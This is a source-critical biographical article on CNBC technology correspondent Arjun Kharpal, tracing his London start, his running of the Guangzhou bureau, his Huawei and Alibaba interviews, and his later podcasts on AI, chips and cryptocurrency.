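# Arjun Kharpal: career as a CNBC technology correspondent covering China

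## Education and first years at CNBC in London, 2013 to 2018

Arjun Kharpal is a British journalist and the senior technology correspondent for the business news network CNBC, based in London. He joined CNBC in 2013, according to RAISE Summit's 2026 conference profile *Arjun Kharpal*, which also gives his job title. He spent his first five years at the network in London before moving to Guangzhou, in southern China, in late 2018.

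CNBC is an American cable channel and website that covers markets, companies and the economy. The cable company Comcast owned it throughout Kharpal's London years, from 2013 to 2018. In January 2026 Comcast spun off many of its television networks into a separate company, Versant Media Group, which now owns CNBC, MS NOW and USA Network, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *CNBC-Parent Versant Tops Forecasts in First Report After Spinoff* (2026). Versant still owned CNBC in late October, when Roush (2026), in *Versant launching new CNBC channel*, wrote about its plans for a channel on entrepreneurs.

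Kharpal works for CNBC International, which runs the network's European and Asian operations from London. Correspondents there report on a fixed subject or place, both in writing and on air. Elizabeth Schulze, who has also been a technology correspondent in the London office, reported for the company's "digital, social and television platforms", according to Paris Fintech Forum's *Elizabeth Schulze*.

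### Education and newspaper work

Kharpal comes from London. He earned a BA in English Literature at the University of York and then an MA in Newspaper Journalism at City University, London, now City St George's, University of London. Both degrees appear in a 2017 speaker profile from Advertising Week, a marketing industry event, and in London Tech Week's *Arjun Kharpal* (2022). Nothing contradicts either degree, but the two passages match almost word for word. They probably come from one biography that Kharpal or CNBC supplied, so the second adds little independent support.

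According to the same two profiles, he had earlier written for the London newspapers The Times, The Telegraph, The Guardian and The Mirror. Neither profile gives dates, articles or the terms on which he worked. Only The Org's *Arjun Kharpal*, an undated entry on a site that publishes company organisation charts, describes the terms. It lists "several journalism internships" at Telegraph Media Group, Guardian News & Media and The Times, but does not mention The Mirror.

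The Org is a weak source on his career, since it also gives the wrong date for his present title, but the timing supports its account here. Kharpal finished his master's degree in 2013 and was at CNBC by that July, which leaves little time for a staff job at even one national newspaper. His work at the four papers was more likely a series of short placements before or during his studies. The Org's claim that he made "significant contributions" to their business and technology reporting comes with no example and is best left aside.

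Kharpal discussed starting his career in an undated interview, evidently from 2019, with Asia Times, a Hong Kong-based news site. The interviewer paraphrased him as saying that he graduated at a difficult time for the media, when traditional companies were struggling to make a profit in the digital era. He concluded, "You have to reinvent yourself all the time to stay relevant," and added that technology reporters should learn to think like technology entrepreneurs. He was speaking after his own move into digital business news had worked out, and he did not say whether he had looked for a newspaper job first.

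### From intern to technology correspondent

Kharpal himself has described only the start of his rise at CNBC. He told That's, an English-language magazine in China, that he had been with the company since July 2013, "starting as an intern in London where I'm from". The interview is undated, but its discussion of the coronavirus outbreak places it in 2020. Accounts of the later steps differ between speaker profiles, a directory entry and *Arjun Kharpal*, an author page on the site of Entrepreneur, an American business magazine that republished some of his CNBC stories.

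| Source | Kind and date | Position at CNBC in London |
|---|---|---|
| That's | Interview, about 2020 | Intern from July 2013 |
| Advertising Week | Speaker profile, 2017 | News assistant for two years, reporter for one, then technology correspondent |
| Entrepreneur | Author page with stories from 2016 | News assistant on the European digital news team |
| The Org | Directory entry, undated | Assistant producer/technology reporter and news assistant; senior technology correspondent "since July 2013" |
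| Asia Times | Interview, about 2019 | Senior technology correspondent before the move to China |
| London Tech Week | Speaker profile, 2022 | Technology correspondent before the move to China |

By his own account, Kharpal joined CNBC as an intern in July 2013, although The Org lists that date under his current title.

Advertising Week's profile is the best source for the middle years. It was written while Kharpal was technology correspondent, and it is the only profile that gives the length of each step. If he spent two years as a news assistant and one as a reporter, counting from July 2013, he would have become technology correspondent in about the middle of 2016, or somewhat later if the internship lasted more than a few weeks. The Org lists an "Assistant Producer/Technology Reporter" job, which could be the formal name of the reporter's post. It puts this job before the news assistant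 job, which would be an odd career direction. Perhaps someone compiled the entry from a list with the newest job at the top.

Entrepreneur describes him as a news assistant beneath stories from March and May 2016. The same description heads a list that includes SpaceX's sixth successful rocket landing, which took place in August 2016. According to Advertising Week, he had stopped being a news assistant about a year before that landing. The simplest explanation is that Entrepreneur wrote one biography, attached it to everything he published there and never updated it. The file name of his portrait on the page slightly supports this, because it begins with a number that, read as a computer timestamp, falls in December 2013. This is not proof, and his promotion may have come later than the 2017 profile implies.

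Sources differ on whether Kharpal was a "senior" technology correspondent in London. Asia Times used the word for his London job, but London Tech Week did not, and neither did Advertising Week while he held the job. The Asia Times phrase is the wording of the interviewer, Huang Wanyi, and not a quotation. Huang wrote the article in Chinese first and then in English, and also gives "senior" as Kharpal's title in Guangzhou, so could easily have applied it to the earlier post as well. London Tech Week's profile calls him senior correspondent in China but technology correspondent in London, a distinction that must have been deliberate. "Technology correspondent" is therefore the better-supported title for the period up to November 2018, although a promotion in the last months before he left would fit both accounts.

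### The early beat

In an interview with That's, Kharpal described his beat in the London years as "the big American firms and the emerging growth of technology in Europe". According to Advertising Week's 2017 profile, he covered companies ranging from Apple and Google to start-ups, and interviewed chief executives, investors and entrepreneurs.

By then, four years after joining as an intern, he also headed "Tech Transformers", a CNBC special report on technology. He wrote for the website and interviewed guests or gave analysis on two of the network's television programmes, "Squawk Box Europe" and "Street Signs".

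Kharpal found much of the material for the European half of his beat in London. He told Asia Times that the city was a major financial centre where a lot of financial technology was developing, and that it had also become a key hub for artificial intelligence.

Paris Blockchain Week's *Arjun Kharpal*, a 2025 speaker profile, dates his coverage of cryptocurrency and blockchain (the shared digital ledgers on which such currencies run) to 2015. If so, he took up the subject while still a news assistant or a new reporter, two years before the Bitcoin boom of 2017 brought it to a general audience. But a blockchain conference has reason to stress his early coverage, and the 2017 profile does not mention cryptocurrency, so it may have been a sideline at first. CfC St. Moritz's *Arjun Kharpal*, another profile from after his return to London, describes the industry as "of particular interest" to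 him but gives no starting date.

### Three stories from 2016

Entrepreneur's author page lists six of his CNBC stories. Some are quick web news items, such as one about a Facebook patent for turning users' faces into emojis and another about an old Pokémon series doing well on Netflix. An editor outside CNBC chose the six, so they are not a fair sample of his output, but three show the range of the job.

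The longest, *App That Recognizes Objects With AI Raises $54 Million*, is about the British start-up Blippar. Blippar (2016) announced on 2 March of that year that it had raised $54 million in a round led by Khazanah Nasional Berhad, the Malaysian government's investment fund. The company made a phone app for what it called visual discovery. A user pointed the camera at an object, and the app recognised it and displayed information about it. Kharpal gave the example of a coffee mug, for which the app would suggest the nearest coffee shops or furniture stores that sold a new set.

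He then explained that brands such as Coca-Cola paid Blippar to make their products recognisable, so that someone who scanned a bottle would get promotions or videos and the brand would get data on who was scanning. The company had 65 million users and 1,000 brands. Its founder, Ambarish Mitra, put revenue growth in 2015 at 200 percent but declined to disclose the figures. Most of the new funding would go towards hiring engineers and winning users. Blippar's announcement also mentioned plans for schools, which Kharpal left out.

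Kharpal raised the question of whether Blippar was a challenger to Google. Mitra said it was not, because people use search for things that are not in front of them and Blippar for things that are. He compared the software to the brain of a five- or six-year-old, able to recognise a car but not its make, and predicted that it would have an 18-year-old's brain in another seven or eight months. Kharpal reported this forecast without comment. The article draws on the company's announcement and a phone call with Mitra, its founder, and includes no rival, customer or outside engineer to test his claims. This is common in quick funding stories, but it means that the growth figure and the forecast depend on Mitra's word.

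A second story, published under Kharpal's byline, came from an interview with Peter Sunde, co-founder of the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay, at a conference in Amsterdam. Sunde told CNBC that Facebook had become so dominant that it was in effect one of the world's largest nations, with Mark Zuckerberg as its dictator. He also complained that people in the technology industry have many responsibilities and "never really discuss these things". On 30 May 2016, Fortune magazine covered the remarks in *Zuckerberg Is Dictator of The World's Largest Nation, Pirate Bay Founder Says* (Ingram, 2016), crediting the CNBC interview.

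The remaining story was about China, where he moved two and a half years later. In May 2016 Apple invested $1 billion in Didi Chuxing, a Chinese ride-hailing company and Uber's main rival in the country. Uber made no official response, but its chief executive, Travis Kalanick, joked on Twitter that his girlfriend owned Apple shares and was therefore a Didi investor. Entrepreneur's copy of the article includes the tweet, dated 13 May.

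Kharpal's *Uber CEO Responded to Apple's $1B Investment in Chinese Rival* used the joke to introduce the business background. Uber had disclosed in February that it was losing over $1 billion a year in China. Didi claimed 87 percent of the market and had the internet companies Alibaba and Tencent among its backers. It was reportedly worth $25 billion, against $62 billion for Uber. Kharpal quoted Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, who wanted to learn about parts of the Chinese market and expected a strong return. Kharpal added that a stake in a company with links to the car industry "seems sensible" because several reports had suggested that Apple was developing an electric car.

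### How his interest in China began

The Didi article covers a Chinese company almost entirely from a Californian perspective, with Kalanick's joke and Cook's explanation but no comment from anyone at Didi. Kharpal later described a similar imbalance in the international media, telling That's that he thought Chinese technology was "perhaps an under-covered area" compared with American companies. He said he "took a very, very keen interest" in China while covering American and European companies in London, and began to learn about the large Chinese technology firms.

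He gave this account in 2020, after he had moved, and people tend to remember the interests they later pursued. Advertising Week's 2017 profile does not mention China. The Didi story is evidence from the time that he was writing about Chinese technology companies by 2016, though any technology reporter might have covered that news that day.

His interest also suited CNBC, which was discussing how to expand its China coverage. By Kharpal's account, "we didn't know what that would look like". CNBC settled on a new bureau in Guangzhou, and Kharpal went there at the end of 2018 to open it.

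## Running CNBC's Guangzhou bureau, 2018 to 2021

CNBC (2018) announced the Guangzhou bureau on 27 November 2018 and described its purpose as "telling the China tech story". Kharpal would head the bureau, and its reporting would appear on television, CNBC.com and social media. *CNBC will open a bureau in Guangzhou* (Roush, 2018) repeated the main points the same day for readers in the American media industry.

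CNBC promised a "state-of-the-art facility" but gave no staff numbers or opening date. A March 2019 speaker profile from the Boao Forum for Asia, an annual conference on the Chinese island of Hainan, says the bureau opened in November 2018, and later profiles repeat this. But with three days left in November, CNBC was still describing "plans to open" the bureau. The profiles probably give the date of Kharpal's own move, which he told Asia Times was that month.

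CNBC's announcement of the move called Kharpal "CNBC Asia's technology correspondent", which all but rules out an earlier promotion to "senior" correspondent in London. The Boao profile, dated 16 March 2019, calls him "senior technology correspondent". If the new title marked a promotion, it came with the move or in the first months after it. The difference may also just be loose wording, since an undated World Economic Forum profile uses both kinds of title, with "China Technology Correspondent" under his name and "senior technology correspondent" in its first sentence.

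From Guangzhou, Kharpal wrote for CNBC's website and appeared on programmes such as "Squawk Box Asia" and "Worldwide Exchange", according to his World Economic Forum profile. He also hosted its technology podcast, "Beyond the Valley".

### Why Guangzhou

KC Sullivan, then president and managing director of CNBC International, said in the announcement that Guangzhou was "home to some of the biggest tech players on the planet". He also said a bureau there would strengthen CNBC's presence across the Greater Bay Area, the economic region that the Chinese government plans to form from Hong Kong, Macao and nine cities in Guangdong province, including Guangzhou and Shenzhen. The marketing agency VML noted that China had rebranded the area, formerly called the Pearl River Delta, to rival Silicon Valley.

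Kharpal gave Asia Times a similar but more concrete explanation in 2019, saying that working in Guangzhou "allows us to get to the heart of China tech stories". He mentioned the city's start-ups and the messaging app WeChat, which has its headquarters there although its owner, Tencent, is based in Shenzhen. He also called Guangzhou part of "a bigger story about the Greater Bay Area". The regional argument is stronger, since Huawei, the subject of his most widely reported interview from these years, is also in Shenzhen.

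Sullivan was speaking from East Tech West, a new CNBC conference that had opened that day in Nansha, a port district of Guangzhou. The timing suggests that the conference was connected to the choice of city, though neither Sullivan nor Kharpal gave it as a reason.

### East Tech West and the Nansha government

In its announcement, CNBC called East Tech West "CNBC's conference" and did not mention a partner. But the Administrative Committee of Nansha District of Guangzhou named CNBC and itself as joint organisers in *East Tech West Conference* (2018), a press release that the state news agency Xinhua helped distribute. China Services Info, a Chinese promotional site, had already described the same arrangement when Nansha presented the conference to guests in London. The district's version is more complete, and CNBC's Max Raven spoke at the London presentation about cooperation with "Chinese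 partners".

The first conference ran from 27 to 29 November 2018. According to the committee, it attracted more than 200 business and technology leaders, including executives or founders from Alibaba, JP Morgan, Microsoft, Didi Chuxing and the self-driving car company Pony.ai. The release, which the district government wrote to promote itself, quoted Sullivan as saying that CNBC was "willing to embark on a path toward shared development with China", which is unusual language for a news executive.

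The conference became a regular event during Kharpal's time in the city. China Daily (2019), a state newspaper, reported that the second conference had over 35 talks and panel discussions, and that participants included Huawei, Nasdaq and the payments company Ant Financial. In November 2020 the organisers split the programme between Nansha and CNBC's London offices, according to the Guangdong news site Newsgd in *Nansha hold East Tech West, delivers the voice of Chinese technology* (2020). The fourth conference ended in Nansha on 2 December 2021.

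None of these accounts shows who paid for the conference, or whether money passed between the district and CNBC. Two pieces of paid content do show what the district wanted readers to think it had gained:

- A sponsored article in the South China Morning Post, *Nansha gained high reputation for its tech innovation potential*, put CNBC's live broadcasts from the event at 18 hours. It credited them with raising Nansha's standing among global audiences, and quoted Sullivan praising the government's investment in infrastructure and transport.
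- A China Daily advertorial, *4th CNBC East Tech West Event amplifies new ideas, voices in Nansha* (2021), described CNBC as having "teamed up with the Nansha government". It claimed that four years of cooperation had boosted CNBC's coverage of innovation in the district.

The claim about coverage comes from an advertisement for Nansha that gives no example of a CNBC story. It would be a serious claim if CNBC had made it. Raven later gave a commercial reason for choosing Nansha. China Daily (2023) paraphrased him as saying that at least one in five of CNBC's most-watched reports concerned China, and that this finding and the audience's interest in innovation had led the company there.

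There is no known statement from CNBC on how it kept its news coverage independent of the district, and no known published criticism of the partnership. Kharpal reported from the conference, according to the World Economic Forum's profile. The partnership does not show how he covered the conference or how he did his other work in China.

### The Huawei interview of April 2019

Five months after the move, Kharpal interviewed Ren Zhengfei, the founder and chief executive of Huawei, then the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment and third-largest smartphone brand. Huawei was also at the centre of a dispute between the United States and China over 5G mobile networks, which countries were beginning to build.

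The US government argued that China could use Huawei's equipment for spying. Its main concern, Reuters reported that April, was a Chinese directive requiring all companies to cooperate with state intelligence work. Huawei replied that it would never share data with the Chinese government. Washington was pressing its allies to keep the company out of their networks, and planned to push for common security measures at a meeting in Prague the following month. Canada had detained Ren's daughter, Meng Wanzhou.

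Ren gave many interviews that year, although Asia Times called Kharpal's exclusive. *Huawei Founder Ren Zhengfei Breaks Silence as Global Pressures Mount* (Barrett, 2019) reported that he had begun speaking to the press in January. By mid-June he had given at least 16 round tables and individual interviews, according to *5G and Huawei's fate* (2019), by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The Los Angeles Times, which also visited the company, described its own meetings as part of "a broader media campaign to humanize the company". Huawei therefore wanted to give Kharpal access, which made the choice of questions more important.

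Kharpal's questions are harder to find than Ren's answers because news reports of the interview mostly quote Ren. Huawei collected Ren's interviews from March and April 2019 in the second volume of *In his own words*, but no transcript of this one has surfaced. The business site EqualOcean names Kharpal as the interviewer and lists three subjects: Huawei's relationship with the Chinese government, its plans for 5G in Europe, and its future strategy.

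Ren argued that European customers who had worked with Huawei for almost 30 years would not abandon it because of politicians. He acknowledged some difficulties in Europe but expected little long-term effect. He cited sales figures for the first quarter of 2019, when consumer revenue grew by more than 70 percent and network equipment revenue by 15 percent. These were the company's own figures, and one good quarter could not show much about network contracts that governments had yet to rule on.

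EqualOcean's summary covers the Chinese state in less detail. Ren supported a German idea for an international agreement banning equipment makers from installing back doors, or hidden ways into a network, and said Huawei wanted to sign one. He said more about state ties in an interview with the French magazine Le Point that appears in Huawei's later volume of transcripts. He said Huawei obeyed Chinese law and paid its taxes but made its own business decisions, and had not received "even a penny of capital" from the government. A promise not to install back doors does not fully answer the American objection, which was about what Chinese law could compel a company to do later.

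### "Open" to Apple

Huawei designed processors and 5G modems, which connect a phone to the network, but had kept them for its own products. In the interview, which CNBC aired on Monday 15 April, Ren was asked about selling them to Apple. His reply, which made news, was "We are open to Apple in this regard," in CNBC's translation from Mandarin, as quoted by AppleInsider.

A week earlier, Engadget had reported in *Huawei is 'open' to selling its 5G modems, but only to Apple* that the company was considering such sales. Asia Times (2019) noted that Yu Chengdong, the head of Huawei's consumer business, had made similar statements before. Kharpal's interview put the founder on record, so other news organisations could attribute what had been a rumour to a named source.

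It also came at an awkward time for Apple. Samsung was already selling a 5G phone in South Korea, and Huawei planned to launch one in June. Apple's only modem supplier, Intel, did not expect to have 5G chips in phones until 2020. Apple was also fighting its former supplier, Qualcomm, in court over patent royalties. The bank UBS had warned that Apple might be unable to ship a 5G iPhone even in 2020.

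Huawei's rotating chairman, Ken Hu, played down the speculation the next day at the company's annual meeting for analysts in Shenzhen. "We have not had discussions with Apple on this issue," he said. Hu added that Huawei did not intend to become a chip vendor competing with Intel and Qualcomm, according to Silicon UK's *Huawei 'Open' To Becoming Apple's 5G Chip Supplier*. His denial of talks is compatible with Ren's earlier statement, which had expressed willingness.

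Analysts disagreed about whether a deal was possible. James Yan of the research firm Counterpoint called Ren's words a "symbolic gesture" and said the US government's answer would likely be "100 percent no". Kiranjeet Kaur of IDC, another research firm, thought Huawei could become a supplier because Apple had so few alternatives. Yan had the stronger case, because the US government was working hard to keep Huawei's equipment out of other countries. Apple declined to comment and settled with Qualcomm on the same Tuesday Hu spoke.

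Ren's confidence about sales also soon looked dated. On 17 May the United States blacklisted Huawei and cut it off from American software and components it needed, TechCentral reported. Ren told another CNBC journalist, Deirdre Bosa, on 19 June that revenue for 2019 might be $100 billion instead of the planned $135 billion. He also acknowledged that phone sales outside China had at one point fallen by 40 percent. Huawei's transcript of the Bosa interview is not a record of Kharpal's separate interview with Ren.

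On 25 July 2019 Huawei posted a video of almost 25 minutes on its YouTube channel, *Huawei: The CNBC Conversation With Ren* (2019), with Kharpal as the interviewer. It could be a longer cut of the April interview or a second conversation. The video's description, a copy of which survives on a personal blog, covers Ren's experience of famine, the $5,000 with which he founded the company, and his promise never to install back doors. The description is Huawei's publicity, so its admiring tone is the company's, not Kharpal's.

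Kharpal's own recorded impressions of Ren are brief. Asia Times paraphrased him as deeply impressed by Ren's calmness and open mind.

### Alibaba and the view from China

Profiles of Kharpal usually mention the Ren interview alongside his interview with Daniel Zhang, then chief executive of the e-commerce company Alibaba. In 2020 the magazine *That's* asked him which of the two was better. He said he would have to be "very diplomatic" and called them different kinds of interview. Alibaba was still growing when he met Zhang, while it was "a testing time for Huawei" when he met Ren. Both men impressed him with their grasp of the industry.

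Kharpal dated the Zhang interview to "around Singles' Day 2018", Alibaba's annual shopping festival on 11 November, about two weeks before CNBC announced the bureau. He therefore did the interview at the very start of his time in China or on a trip just before it, and CNBC already had access to Alibaba's chief executive without an office in Guangzhou.

Kharpal told Asia Times that living in China had taught him how consumers there ran their lives through apps for payment, food delivery and shopping. He also thought that technology was developing faster in China than in Britain, which he attributed to the size of the market. With more than a billion consumers, he said, many companies "are able to scale up very quickly", which is difficult in a small country. This is a fair explanation of why a successful Chinese app could grow so large, but it omits the barriers that kept foreign rivals such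 as Google and Facebook out of the market.

In 2020, during the coronavirus outbreak, Kharpal told *That's* that Alibaba had opened an online clinic through its payment app, Alipay, and its shopping app, Taobao. He saw this as a new use for products that people already had. Alibaba and Huawei had also produced algorithms for analysing CT scans, though he attributed the speed of the analysis to the companies' own account, saying "they're claiming it can be done in seconds". He thought the outbreak might give the companies data to improve their health technology, and perhaps a new line of business. The edited interview does not include any discussion of what patients might think of that use of their data.

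*That's* also asked whether he missed reporting on the trade war, which had dropped out of the headlines. To some extent he did. "One thing I've noticed since moving to China is the increasing politicization of technology," he said. He thought the speed of China's rise had led to "soul searching in America" about strategy for 5G and artificial intelligence. He expected the dispute to return once the pandemic eased, because it was "happening regardless of the virus". But in May 2020, with the pandemic still spreading, the United States tightened its restrictions on the chips that Huawei could buy.

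### Columns for City AM

Kharpal gave his own views on the Huawei dispute in City AM, a London business newspaper. His author page there lists five pieces. Two are about Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 phone and date from 2016, when he was still in London. A third, on the threat artificial intelligence poses to jobs, is undated, but it is probably from London too because it comes next in the list and opens with a conversation with his Uber driver. The two most recent appear to be from early 2020, when he was in Guangzhou.

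The later of these, *America has few options to take on Huawei in a 5G fight*, appears to date from February 2020, because it says Britain agreed "last month" to give Huawei a limited role in its 5G networks, and Britain made that decision in late January. The article has no visible opinion label, but it is an opinion piece in substance, since Kharpal argues for a position throughout and quotes nobody.

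Kharpal begins with the American accusation of spying and Huawei's denial, then argues that Washington's real problem is that it has no alternative to offer. The United States had strong chip companies such as Qualcomm and Intel, but no company that could supply a complete 5G network. Officials had suggested buying controlling stakes in Ericsson and Nokia, Huawei's two main competitors, or backing a different network design. Kharpal sees no coherent policy in this and thinks it is "just too late" to build a rival from scratch. Huawei was reportedly cheaper, which experts attributed to help from the Chinese state. It also held key patents and had helped write the technical standards.

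He proposed that the US government fund an alliance of existing companies. Qualcomm and Cisco could join Samsung, Nokia and Ericsson in offering countries a full package without Huawei. He called this a near-term fix and said the United States would still have to decide what role it wanted in whatever technology came after 5G.

The industrial half of the argument is persuasive, but he underestimated how much political pressure could achieve without an American alternative. In July 2020, five months after the article, Britain reversed its decision and ordered operators to remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. New American sanctions had made Huawei's chip supply too uncertain, and operators could buy from Nokia and Ericsson without any alliance.

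The headline of the other column from this period, on the World Economic Forum in Davos, describes big technology companies' calls for more regulation as "a chance to increase their power". Both columns go further than the analysis he gave in interviews, and his opinions are easier to find in them than in his news reports.

### When he left

CNBC announced Kharpal's arrival in Guangzhou but seems not to have announced his departure. The best evidence for when he left is a 2026 speaker profile from SXSW London, a technology and culture festival, which says he "spent three years in Guangzhou". Three years from November 2018 would put his return around late 2021, but the figure is probably rounded, so the actual date could be several months earlier or later.

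London Tech Week's profile for June 2022 still placed Kharpal in Guangzhou, but its opening repeats the Boao Forum's text of March 2019 word for word, so the organisers were probably using an old biography. The World Economic Forum's page, which has a 2024 copyright line, also places him there. Late 2021 remains the most likely date for his departure from Guangzhou, though only the SXSW profile supports it directly.

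## Back in London: AI, chips and his present role

Kharpal returned to London as senior technology correspondent, the title he had held in Guangzhou, but with more subjects to cover. In China his job was to report on Chinese technology. An undated profile from Blockworks, a cryptocurrency news and events company, lists Asia first among his subjects, followed by the largest technology companies, semiconductors, AI and cryptocurrency.

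His television work has changed less. According to SXSW London's profile from May 2026, he reports for programmes including "Squawk Box Europe" and "Worldwide Exchange" and writes for CNBC.com. He appeared on "Squawk Box Europe" before he left for China and on "Worldwide Exchange" while he was there. A newer part of his job is hosting "Built for Billions", a series about how the world's biggest technology firms work. The profile gives no start date for the series and does not name any of the companies, so it is hard to tell how much of his time it takes.

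### Old details in new profiles

Several profiles online in 2026 mix his present job with older facts. Blockworks calls him "Senior Technology Reporter" in its heading and "Senior Technology Correspondent" in the text. One of the World Economic Forum's two pages on him still places him in Guangzhou. The other, with a 2026 copyright line, places him in London but calls him co-host of "Beyond the Valley", a podcast name that CNBC dropped in January 2026.

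The CfC St. Moritz biography has the oldest text. Its first lines place Kharpal in London, but it then describes his work as strengthening CNBC's presence across the Greater Bay Area. It also lists "Intel CEO Bob Swan" among the people he has interviewed. Swan left Intel in February 2021, when Kharpal was still in China, so someone probably updated the opening of a biography from his time in Guangzhou and left the rest unchanged.

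The SXSW London and London Tech Week profiles from June 2026 are better guides to his present role. They match almost word for word, so they count as one source, which must have come from Kharpal or CNBC. None of these pages mentions a change of role after June 2026, but that is weak evidence that his role is unchanged because organisers are slow to update them. The latest firmly dated evidence of him at work is a podcast episode from 16 June.

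### From "Beyond the Valley" to "The Tech Download"

CNBC started "Beyond the Valley" in 2018, the year Kharpal moved to Guangzhou. By late 2024 he was presenting it with a colleague, Tom Chitty. They usually talked to one or two guests for about half an hour, on subjects as varied as quantum computers, augmented-reality glasses and the space programmes of India and China. For the last episode of 2024, they invited colleagues to make predictions for 2025. Other reporters discussed cryptocurrency, European regulation and financial technology. Kharpal, still the programme's China specialist three years after leaving Guangzhou, discussed the technology dispute between the United States and China.

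In 2025 he recorded many of his interviews at conferences. He went to the World Economic Forum in Davos, Paris Blockchain Week, and Converge Live, a CNBC event in Singapore. He returned to Singapore in the autumn for a technology festival, where he interviewed Tessa Wijaya, co-founder of the Indonesian payments company Xendit. The interview became CNBC's *Why cross-border payments are Asia's next big tech frontier*, the last episode under the old name.

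CNBC listed 17 episodes for 2025. Six were about cryptocurrency and only two were mainly about a Chinese company.

The podcast came back as "The Tech Download" on 14 January 2026, with Kharpal in London and Steve Kovach, a CNBC technology reporter, in New York. CNBC promised listeners technology stories and "what they mean for your money". Each season was to cover a single topic. The first was about Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and consisted of three episodes of interviews, all released that month.

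The partnership was short. On 26 February, Roush (2026) reported in *CNBC tech reporter Kovach is departing* that Kovach was leaving CNBC in a restructuring. The podcast released no episodes between 29 January and 3 June, and Kharpal did the interviews alone when it resumed.

In June 2026 the Apple Podcasts page for CNBC's *The Tech Download* still named both Kharpal and Kovach as hosts, and SXSW London's profile called Kharpal "co-host". A newer description on the podcast directory Radoxo names Kharpal alone and leaves out the plan for single-topic seasons. The two guests in June came from different companies, which suggests that CNBC dropped, or at least set aside, the season format when Kovach left.

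### DeepSeek and the dispute over chips

The most important China story of Kharpal's London years so far began on 20 January 2025, when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Within a week, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. R1 seemed to match OpenAI's models at a much lower cost. Investors began to doubt that AI companies needed so many expensive chips, and on 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of those chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value.

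"Beyond the Valley" covered the shock three days later in CNBC's *DeepSeek* (2025). The programme notes do not name a guest or presenter. Kharpal's part in the episode is inferred from his role as the podcast's regular host, so its arguments cannot safely be credited to him.

The notes list questions for discussion, including how a private company had surprised investors, whether spending on chips would fall, and whether DeepSeek was good news for Chinese chipmakers or a serious threat to American firms. The programme also dealt with the choice between open and closed models and the limits on what DeepSeek's chatbot would discuss. CNBC wrote that the model was "reportedly built for a fraction" of what American companies spent. It was right to be cautious, because the best-known figure, under $6 million, covered only the final training run of the model on which DeepSeek built R1, and left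 out earlier research and the purchase of chips.

Technology companies continued to increase their chip purchases, and in October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion.

It is harder to say whether Chinese chipmakers would benefit, because that depends on export controls, which are government limits on the goods companies may sell to a given country. The United States had used them to keep Nvidia's best AI chips out of China, which gave Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek, encouraged by Chinese officials, tried to train its next model on Huawei's chips but could not, and had to delay the release.

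Nvidia suffered too. In October 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said its share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero. He said this in an interview with the trading firm Citadel Securities, not with Kharpal, according to *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (Ma, 2025). He was arguing for looser rules, which would benefit Nvidia.

In December the US government allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a powerful chip though not its newest. China then blocked the shipments, but by late January 2026 it was reportedly ready to make exceptions for some important companies, according to PC Gamer's *DeepSeek has reportedly been given conditional approval by the Chinese government*.

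DeepSeek has meanwhile tried to avoid depending on either Nvidia or Huawei. In July 2026 Reuters reported, citing three unnamed sources, that it was designing its own chip, as summarised in Capacity's *China's DeepSeek reportedly developing in-house AI chip to cut Nvidia, Huawei reliance* (2026). The chip would run finished models, not train new ones. The project had begun about a year earlier and was still at an early stage.

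*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from CFR, another American think tank, estimates that Huawei would produce AI computing power equal to about 5 percent of Nvidia's total in 2025 and only 2 percent in 2027. The article argues for keeping export controls, so its conclusion calls for some caution. But its assumptions are generous to Huawei, including 800,000 chips for 2025, twice the highest public estimate.

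These reports suggest that investors drew the wrong lesson in January 2025. DeepSeek showed that a Chinese company could do more with fewer chips, but it still needed chips that China could not make in large enough numbers or at high enough quality.

### Interviews on Huawei, chips and driverless cars

Other episodes do name Kharpal as an interviewer. In autumn 2024 he and Chitty asked Bryan Ma, an analyst at the research firm IDC, whether China could create a global rival to the phone operating systems Android and iOS. Huawei had just released a version of its HarmonyOS system that reportedly no longer relied on Android. Kharpal had followed earlier parts of this story in Guangzhou. The American blacklist of 2019 had cut Huawei's new phones off from Google's apps and forced the company to develop its own software. In May 2025 Huawei extended HarmonyOS to laptops.

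On 5 March 2025 he spoke to Sunghyun Park, chief executive of Rebellions, a South Korean start-up that designs AI chips and hopes to compete with Nvidia. According to CNBC, investors had recently valued Rebellions at over $1 billion. Park talked about the future of AI chips and South Korea's attempt to build its own AI supply chain. Rebellions raised another $250 million that September.

Kharpal's most clearly China-focused interview of the year followed on 9 April, with James Peng, co-founder and chief executive of the self-driving car company Pony.ai. In 18 minutes on stage in Singapore, they discussed progress in driverless technology, the future of autonomous vehicles in China and elsewhere, and what CNBC called "global challenges". Pony.ai had sent people to the first East Tech West in Nansha in 2018. In November 2025 the company, already listed on Nasdaq, also listed its shares in Hong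 Kong.

After moving back to London, Kharpal could still reach the heads of Chinese companies when they travelled to international conferences. But he could no longer easily learn about Chinese technology by living among the people who used it, as he had described doing to Asia Times in 2019.

None of the podcast's guests between January and June 2026 came from a Chinese company, and the June episodes were about who controls computing power and what kind of devices will use it. The podcast is only part of his work, so this does not mean he stopped reporting on China.

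On 3 June, Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, told Kharpal why he thought access to tokens was becoming a strategic priority. Tokens are the small pieces of text that AI models process, and companies pay for AI by the token. Mensch also discussed AI sovereignty, the idea that a country or region should not depend on foreign suppliers for AI. Mistral is the best-known European alternative to those suppliers and would profit if governments agreed with him.

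Cristiano Amon, chief executive of the American chip company Qualcomm, was the guest on 16 June. Kharpal had interviewed him at Davos in early 2025, together with Volvo's Jim Rowan, about AI in cars. This time Amon predicted that people would keep their phones but let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks across several apps for the user, do much of the operating. He compared the arrival of agents to the rise of apps. He thought smart glasses were a natural device for AI because they sit close to the eyes, ears and mouth. All these products would need more powerful and efficient chips, which Qualcomm sells. Amon also acknowledged that shortages of memory chips were holding the industry back.

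### Cryptocurrency

The six cryptocurrency episodes came out in the first four months of 2025, as the new Trump administration was promising friendlier rules. Kharpal's guests included Richard Teng of Binance, one of the largest exchanges; Jeremy Allaire of Circle, which issues a digital currency tied to the dollar; and Charles Hoskinson, founder of the Cardano blockchain.

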